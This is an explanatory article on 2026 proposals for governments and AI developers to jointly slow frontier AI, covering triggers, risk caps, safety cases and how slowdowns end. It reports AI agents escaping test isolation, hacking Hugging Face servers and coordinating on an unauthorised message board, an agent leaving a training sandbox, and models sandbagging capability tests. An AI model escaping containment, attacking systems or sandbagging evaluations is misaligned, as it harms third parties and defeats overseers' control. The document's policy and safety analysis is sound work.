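# Joint Government and Developer Frameworks for Deciding When to Slow AI Development

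## What a joint slowdown framework is and why it was proposed

A joint slowdown framework is an arrangement in which governments and the companies that build the most advanced AI decide in advance when development should slow, by how much, and for how long. People have argued for slowing AI since at least 2023, but the idea became a practical matter in 2026. That July, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help create the means for a slowdown. In September, the leaders of four rival companies publicly agreed that the pace had to come down, though neither they nor the employees had a finished design.

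### The terms

The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models existing or in training at a given time, and the frontier developers that build them. The developers that come up repeatedly are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. The non-profit Future of Life Institute argued in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because compute is measurable and the chips come through a highly centralised supply chain.

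AI R&D automation, the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produce better AI models, was well under way by mid-2026. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic reported in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025.

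If automation goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, a process in which each generation of AI speeds up the building of the next. People use the term for different degrees of this process. In June, Anthropic reserved it for a system that could design and build its own successor without human help, and wrote that AI had not reached that point. In September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI's growing ability to build the next generation, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The two accounts probably differ partly because AI progressed over the summer and partly because they define the term differently.

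A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training or release. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping training. In Amodei's version, companies would take enough time to align their models (make them reliably pursue what their developers intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The two ideas overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes pausing the company's largest planned run of one kind of training while smaller runs continued, and stresses that the company had not paused all research or its products.

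### Why neither side can do it alone

A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors and may not make anyone safer. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead explained that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. They might all prefer that everyone slow down, but none can bring that about by slowing first. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a lone pause would change which company leads and do little else. The companies could agree to slow down together, but each would need a way to verify that the others were complying, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products may break US competition law.

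Governments can impose the same rule on every company in their territory at the same time, but the companies hold most of the information governments would need, such as what a model in training can do, how it behaves in tests and how much of the companies' research is done by AI. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argued that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible without this information, and wanted stronger domestic disclosure rules first.

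Governments also move slowly. Felstead cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. Few legislatures pass anything in that time. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the signers said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They therefore called on the frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves that third parties could verify. They added that they did not see this as a replacement for action by states, the federal government or international bodies.

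### From the 2023 letter to the calls of June 2026

The first prominent attempt was much more demanding and achieved none of its aims. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, and The Decoder listed Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the early signatories.

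No company paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay on how a moratorium might work, adds that nobody had the means to monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one, and that most of the debate had skipped the details needed to settle it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says the models of 2026 are capable enough, and misbehave in interesting enough ways, that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

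Companies meanwhile made conditional promises. In an if-then commitment, a developer states in advance what step it will take if its models reach a certain level of danger. OpenAI's safety policy contains one. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the company has pledged to pause development at its highest risk tier, "critical", until it can build better controls. The pledge binds only OpenAI, and it awkwardly leaves the company to judge whether its own model has reached that tier. In July 2026, several outside safety experts thought an OpenAI model might have reached it, and the company neither confirmed nor denied this.

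In June 2026 two of the leading developers began calling for broader arrangements to slow AI development. Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, proposed that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* noted that this fit poorly with the company's stated goal of building an automated AI researcher.

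Sceptics doubted Anthropic's motive as well as its proposed method. The company had confidentially filed to go public only days before publishing its essay, and a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, if only because Musk would never agree to one.

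### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

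Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their finding that some 700 agents (copies of a model, each working through a task on its own) attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to improve their scores on a test, but OpenAI found that they had misunderstood how it would be graded and that the attack did not help them.

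The order in which people found out matters for any scheme that relies on developers to raise the alarm. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, went to law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day. The victim therefore made the first report to the authorities, although OpenAI staff, who were best placed to recognise the problem, had seen parts of it for some weeks without connecting them.

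OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and listed "pacing capabilities when needed" among the lessons. Anthropic and Meta have both since said that their own models hacked real-world systems during testing. Amodei cites the incident as one of two reasons to slow down; the other is that using AI to build AI speeds up development. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident does not establish that forecast, but it does show that a leading developer could lose track of its own agents for weeks.

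### The July letter and the September endorsements

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development as it becomes automated, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

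The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. Amodei signed, along with Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Support was uneven across companies. An early tally that the blogger TheZvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists 546 signers from Anthropic, close to a tenth of its staff, compared with 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9 percent). SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. The letter is good evidence that many senior people in the industry are worried, but weaker evidence about the rank and file.

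It also sets no trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance that would start a slowdown, and names no body with the power to order one. TheZvi, who supports the letter, thinks it needed careful wording to get so many signatures, since people could agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing that one was due. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the wording conceded too much. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once.

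On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July signers, who had wanted the option to slow down later. He wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and he proposed three steps. First, developers would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to their systems and staff. Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and some limit on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, because the US companies' lead over China limits how much they can safely slow down by themselves.

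Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", three months after Giansiracusa had named Musk as the man who would never slow down. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. These were short social media posts, written 51 days before the US midterm elections, while members of Congress were pressing for action. Berkowitz suggests that a public show of restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the announcement was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies already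 in the lead.

### The camps, and five questions for any design

Some people want a halt now, including Soares and the more than 134,000 signers of a 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute. The statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. The July signers want the ability to pace development when the need arises, and Amodei thinks it has arisen. Others oppose any government slowdown. Sacks does so because he expects China to catch up, while the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in a thread quoted by Willison (2026) that self-improving AI should be spread widely rather than held back.

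All of them have to deal with the same practical questions. In March 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball put several to advocates of a US–China pause, which Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reprinted: what measurable goal would the two countries have to meet before the pause could end, who would decide that they had met it, and what if they disagreed? By July Ball was working at OpenAI and had signed the letter, on the ground that failing to plan for a slowdown would be negligent. Anthropic's list from June is similar. A credible pause, it wrote, has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. With the scope of the limits and the means of verification added, this makes five questions that one can put to any arrangement:

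1. What starts it?
2. Who decides?
3. What does it restrict?
4. How do outsiders check it?
5. What ends it?

The July letter leaves all five open. OpenAI's pledge has a start (the "critical" tier) and an end (better controls), but it restricts only one company. The 2023 letter was fairly definite about the start, which was immediate, and about the restriction, which covered training beyond GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made clear that the restriction did not cover other research or existing products. The letter required verification but gave no method. Its organisers were not fully consistent about the ending. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, while the institute's policy brief three weeks later described one with no fixed length, lasting until developers had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe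 beyond a reasonable doubt.

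## The conditions that would start and end a slowdown

A trigger consists of a measurement, a threshold, and a consequence that follows when the measurement crosses the threshold. The proposals of 2026 use four kinds of measurement: what models can do in tests, how far AI has automated AI research, what has already gone wrong, and how likely experts think a catastrophe is. The choice of measurement also affects how a slowdown can end, because a government that cannot tell when development has become too dangerous will have just as much trouble telling when it is safe to resume.

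### Dangerous-capability tests

Most of the companies' existing commitments depend on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer gives a model tasks related to a feared harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a network, and compares the results with a threshold it chose in advance. If-then commitments usually require the developer to add safeguards when a model reaches that threshold, and sometimes to stop.

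Anthropic published an influential early set of these commitments in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says the company originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* credits the policy with making such commitments more prominent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks, and many other companies promised in the Seoul commitments to write one.

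The appeal of a conditional pause was partly political. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, once argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree to pause if certain conditions arose, and that this consensus could be much broader than any for an immediate pause. A reader quoted the argument back to him in the comments on his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) because Anthropic had by then loosened its own conditions.

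That loosening, in February 2026, exposed the main weakness of a voluntary if-then commitment, which is that the company can rewrite the trigger and probably will when keeping it would hurt the company. Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. The LessWrong contributor had already complained that the policy never strictly required a pause. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its reason is the same competitive problem that led people to ask for government help.

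A test can also saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a moderately capable model from a very capable one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated. A low score on such a test was good evidence that a model could not yet do dangerous work, but a near-perfect score may mean that the model is dangerous or only that the test was too easy. Developers then have to rely on judgement at the level of capability where a fixed threshold would have been most useful.

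### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

OpenAI has proposed a broader version of the capability threshold. On 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. They propose that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

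This differs from an ordinary if-then commitment in what it is meant to prevent. Dangerous-capability tests check for particular harms, but Altman and Brockman also worry about the gap between AI and people. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding".

OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N successive words of a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what modern AI can do comes from training one very good predictor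 on a huge body of text. If so, perplexity would track the source of many abilities at once, and developers could use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity saturates more slowly than a test with a maximum score, but it would make an awkward threshold on its own. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both measure the same text and neither has trained on it. Perplexity measures how well the underlying model predicts text, so it misses much of what later training and tools add. No point on the scale corresponds to human intelligence, or to the ability to take over a network. Altman and Brockman partly avoid this problem by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers could then build more capable models if monitoring improved, which is a sensible incentive if someone independent judges the monitoring.

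Constantin notes that the memo gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal cannot stop any particular model until somebody sets that figure, but Downes's description undersells the idea of having to prove safeguards before each step.

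### Measures of AI R&D automation

Other triggers depend on how much AI contributes to its own development. About a week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposed a milestone called Automated Coder in *How to pace the US frontier*. AI reaches this milestone when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The group's members give median estimates for its arrival ranging from 2027 to 2030, and all of them are confident that aggressive pacing should have begun by roughly the time AI reaches it.

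Nobody can directly observe whether AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, because no company will run the experiment that would show it. The share of a company's code that AI writes is easy to count, but it doesn't settle the question, because AI can write nearly all the code while human engineers remain indispensable for deciding what to build and catching serious mistakes. The AI Futures Project also worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

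Anthropic's threshold instead concerns the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two conditions in the company's policy, either of which would meet the threshold. The first is that a single model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest model is close to that. The second is that the pace at which AI capabilities improve doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate.

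The doubling condition has several qualifications:

- Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- The trend must look likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues.
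- Anthropic can meet the condition by observing the doubling or by expecting it.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold, since other bottlenecks could keep capabilities from improving twice as fast. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous. TheZvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's risk thresholds have changed from simple statements to more detailed ones. The extra detail makes the threshold easier to check, but it is also a reminder to outsiders that the company can rewrite it.

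On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the earlier judgement was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

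There is good reason to count expectations, because by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in another a week later it added that this had happened before. The measurement is also rough. In August the company put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold by 15 July.

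Outsiders can check an observation much more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when it expects it. Anthropic also withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors. A company could therefore declare a threshold met too early or too late without the public being able to tell.

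Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and by other AI systems. The company also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports that outsiders review. These measures may help, but Anthropic can carry them out while developing models at full speed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its October roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may need an addition that deals with the speed of research.

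### Incidents

Incidents are the easiest trigger to explain, since using them requires no forecast and no agreement about what a test score means. They have worked at least once, when OpenAI paused in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. A framework would need a threshold for severity. The Hugging Face attack did little damage but involved a serious loss of control. A threshold based on control would give earlier warning, because damage may stay small until a much more capable model fails in the same way.

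An incident trigger starts a slowdown only after something has gone wrong. The AI Futures Project argues that learning from failures cannot work when a single failure would be irreversible. The trigger also depends on people detecting incidents and reporting them honestly, even though their own work would then slow down. Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. Disclosure alone does not slow development, so a framework would still have to attach a consequence to it.

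That consequence could discourage useful testing. Alek Westover makes the related point in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that if a company must stop when a model behaves badly, it has a reason to avoid tasks that might reveal bad behavior, such as hacking tests. The public would then know less about what the models can do. Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating failures that occur in a contained test and are promptly reported by the company more leniently than failures discovered by a victim.

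A general slowdown may also be too broad a response. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw that model and fix the problem before using it again. Slowing other research would probably help, but it would not remove the model that caused the problem. Westover thinks the incidents of 2026 already show that development at maximum speed is unsafe, which would mean that a trigger based on incidents was met months ago.

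### Estimated risk

The most direct trigger is a limit on the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project considers such a limit the best system if governments can make it work. Several independent assessors, each with employee-level access to a company, would estimate the probability that its operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. A company above the limit would have to lower its risk by slowing down or by other means, such as using a less efficient but safer kind of AI.

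The group gives an example using numbers it considers highly uncertain. It supposes that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An unrestrained transition would carry a 75 percent chance of takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out to roughly 1 percent risk per company per month.

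The calculation treats each month of each company's operation as a separate 1 percent risk of takeover. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so the chance of a takeover is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. By the same method, the 75 percent chance without restraints corresponds to about 2.5 percent per company-month. The cap would require companies to cut their monthly risk by about 60 percent.

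But the transition would take 18 months at full speed, and the cap is meant to slow it down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. If the United States used that whole year to slow down, the transition would last 30 months, and the same monthly cap would allow much more total risk.

| Companies | Months | Monthly cap for each company | Total risk |
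|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 1% | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 1% | 60% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.57% | 40% |
| 4 | 18 | 1% | 52% |

The monthly cap therefore needs to be lower if the slowdown is longer or involves more companies. A government would do better to set a risk budget for the whole period and divide it among the companies and months. The group expects less risk early in the transition than later, so the shares need not be equal.

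These totals also assume that the companies' risks are independent. If all three rely on the same alignment method and would fail together, the total over 18 months could be as low as 1 − 0.99^18, about 17 percent. Assessors would have to judge both how large each risk is and how much the risks overlap.

The AI Futures Project itself calls the 1 percent figure enormously high and compares it with aviation. It says the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per aircraft flight-hour. With roughly 730 hours in a month, a 1 percent monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit. The harm would also be far worse, since the AI figure covers the permanent disempowerment of humanity and possibly its extinction. The group proposes 1 percent because it doubts that companies could do much better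 during such rapid change, but that is not a good reason to consider the risk acceptable.

Aviation engineers can also test parts until they fail and draw on records from many flights. AI assessors have no record of takeovers to estimate a rate from. Suppose two assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2 percent and a third puts it at 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.1 percent, and the company breaches the cap because of one person's judgement. If the third assessor were replaced by someone who agreed with the other two, the company would pass easily. A dispute over who should do the estimating could therefore decide the result, even though a risk cap looks more exact than the other triggers.

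### Automatic limits and reviews

Some triggers impose a limit automatically as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold, while others only require someone to review the situation and decide. Amodei wants both kinds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his proposal for a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period. Separately, the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, after following a defined administrative process.

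The waiting period would begin without anyone having to show that a particular model was dangerous. Officials would still have to decide what "significantly" more capable means, but they could do that in advance. To block a model, they would have to judge the model itself, and the company, having spent a great deal on it, would probably resist. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but supports the blocking power because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

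Automatic rules are harder to abuse than discretionary risk assessments. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, while a limit on compute would apply to all frontier companies alike. Somebody could still bribe an official to ignore a violation, but investigators can prove a false compute figure more easily than a biased judgement. However, an automatic rule will sometimes stop harmless work, and it cannot respond to a danger its designers did not foresee.

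Stock exchanges and drug regulators can stop an activity quickly and then decide whether it should resume. A similar approach would suit AI. A short, limited hold causes little enough disruption to be automatic, and it gives reviewers time to decide whether a longer one is needed.

The rules also have to define which models they cover. VandeHei and Allen report David Sacks's objection that Amodei's requirements impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. Applying the rules only above a minimum capability level would exempt most of those small models. This would not satisfy safety advocates who worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, but that problem is separate from the pace of frontier development.

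### Early and late triggers

A threshold has to be set below the dangerous level, because capabilities keep growing while people measure them, argue about the results and carry out a decision. If an ability doubles every T months and the whole process takes L months, the threshold should be at 2^(−L/T) of the dangerous level. On METR's measure, software task length doubles every four months, so a six-month process would put the threshold at about 35 percent of the dangerous length.

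A trigger for a slowdown assumes that somebody knows which level is dangerous. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the abilities to develop AI safely, to evaluate its risks, and to restrain its development when necessary. A trigger uses the evaluation of risks to decide when restraint begins. The less reliable the evaluation, the earlier restraint has to begin, in the extreme case immediately. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. A slower car would still go over the edge, so Häggström wants it to stop.

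Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would forgo great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely if they make the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland doubts that a year or two of work will be enough to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations with China. They disagree about when to start mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is, and neither proposes a test that would settle that question soon.

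Some people who take the danger seriously also make a reasonable case for waiting. The AI Futures Project points out that slowing down early adds time mainly at low levels of capability. Time is more valuable later in the transition, because the risks are greater then and AIs could help more with safety research. An early slowdown might also use up part of the American lead over China before that lead is most needed.

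Westover replies that a late slowdown may work less well than developers expect. It would leave little time for international coordination, and other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. Slowing now requires a sacrifice, which makes it a credible sign of seriousness. The AI Futures Project adds that an early start sets a precedent and gives institutions practice. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin at once, but all of them favour trying a moderate version immediately. The strongest argument for an early trigger seems to be that a pilot is useful even if the danger turns out to be years away.

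### Gaming the measurement

Companies have a reason to stay just below any threshold that would trigger a slowdown. They might train a model to underperform on tests of AI research ability, a practice called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this. Auditors could give the model extra training on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use other AIs to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to do badly. Regulators could also keep some tests private so that developers could not prepare for them.

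Estimates of risk need different protection. A company cannot train assessors to underperform, but it can argue with them, withhold context or favour those with a reputation for leniency. The group expects heavy pressure of this kind and admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist it. Using several measurements would help if crossing the threshold on any one were enough to start a review. If a review required crossing all the thresholds, a company could prevent it by manipulating only the measurement that was easiest to influence.

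### How a slowdown would end

The simplest way to end a slowdown is to set an end date in advance. Companies can plan around a fixed term, and governments find it easier to accept. Amodei's waiting period works this way for each model. But a fixed date doesn't depend on whether anyone has solved the problem. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that halting progress and later resuming it in a worse position would be a blunder. That could easily happen after a fixed pause if competitors had caught up and the safety research had produced little.

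Requiring the developer to make a safety case would make the end of a slowdown depend on evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the version Westover describes, outside auditors examine the argument, and if they find it unconvincing, the company must halt development until it deals with their objections. For frontier development, the AI Futures Project would expect a company to have plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to the company's data centre. The company would also have to show that its managers would follow those plans under pressure.

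OpenAI's proposal would similarly require a developer to prove its safeguards before going past the next threshold. This kind of exit condition rewards safety work, because a company that finds a safer method can resume sooner. Under a fixed term, it would have to wait for the end date.

Westover objects that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects them to give in, so dangerous development would continue with official approval. Strict auditors, on the other hand, might never be satisfied, which would delay the benefits of AI and could allow a hostile country to take the lead. A safety case is probably a good condition for resuming narrow activities that auditors understand, but the science is not yet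 advanced enough for it to be the only way to end a general slowdown.

A renewal vote is a compromise in which the slowdown lapses on a fixed date unless the responsible body votes to extend it. The vote gives that body a regular occasion to review new evidence, and it is clear from the start that development resumes if the members cannot agree. A more cautious design would keep the limits in place until the body votes to remove them. Experts are likely to remain divided, so the default will often decide the outcome. Dean Ball asks what happens when two countries disagree over whether a pause has achieved its goal, and that case also needs a default set in advance.

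A staged return would lift the limits gradually. In one possible sequence from the AI Futures Project, companies would at first devote all their compute to external inference, meaning they would run finished models for outside customers and train nothing new. Later the government might lower that requirement to 70 percent and reserve 25 percent for safety research whose results companies must publish, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. Officials would measure how capabilities responded and adjust the shares. Similarly, Leicht prefers pacing to a pause because a government can speed development up or slow it down as conditions change. A mistaken decision to resume does less damage under a staged return, provided officials get the measurements soon enough to reverse it.

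### What the time is for

A slowdown makes AI safer only if people use the time well, as Amodei stressed in September. Westover suggests using it to protect the companies against theft by foreign states, work on alignment without improving capabilities too much, develop a proper science of risk assessment, and seek an international ban on powerful AI until scientists know how to build it safely. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of compute for capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

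The condition for ending a slowdown depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to improve a company's security, officials can test whether that security keeps out skilled attackers, and could end the slowdown once it does. They can also check whether an international agreement exists by a certain date. Alignment research and a science of risk assessment have no such clear point of completion. A slowdown will therefore be easier to end if its framework names a specific purpose instead of referring only to safety, although there may be pressure to choose whichever purpose is easiest to complete.

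### The jump when limits lift

AI could advance very fast once the limits imposed by a slowdown were lifted. During the slowdown, companies would still own their chips and might buy more, and their researchers would keep having ideas. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder". Even during a complete ban on training, companies might prepare data for future models, and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing ones.

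Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64 percent to 19 percent. If the limit ended suddenly, the company could more than triple its compute for that research. If its total compute had doubled in the meantime, the increase would be nearly sevenfold. The slowdown would then have postponed some of the danger and concentrated it in a shorter period.

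Redirecting the compute to customers and safety research is a partial remedy. The chips remain available when the limits end, but by then the company has more safety research to draw on. A staged return deals with the jump more directly, since no company gets all its research capacity back at once. Keeping capability thresholds in force after the slowdown also helps, because a sudden advance would then trigger another slowdown. All these measures depend on the slowdown ending as planned, and are little use if an agreement collapses and each country rushes to get ahead.

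For that case, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" between countries, which would deprive both sides of the chips they need to race. It considers this less important for a slowdown within the United States, which could last only about a year and would leave less unused computing capacity. An international slowdown could last for decades and would need a much more careful ending.

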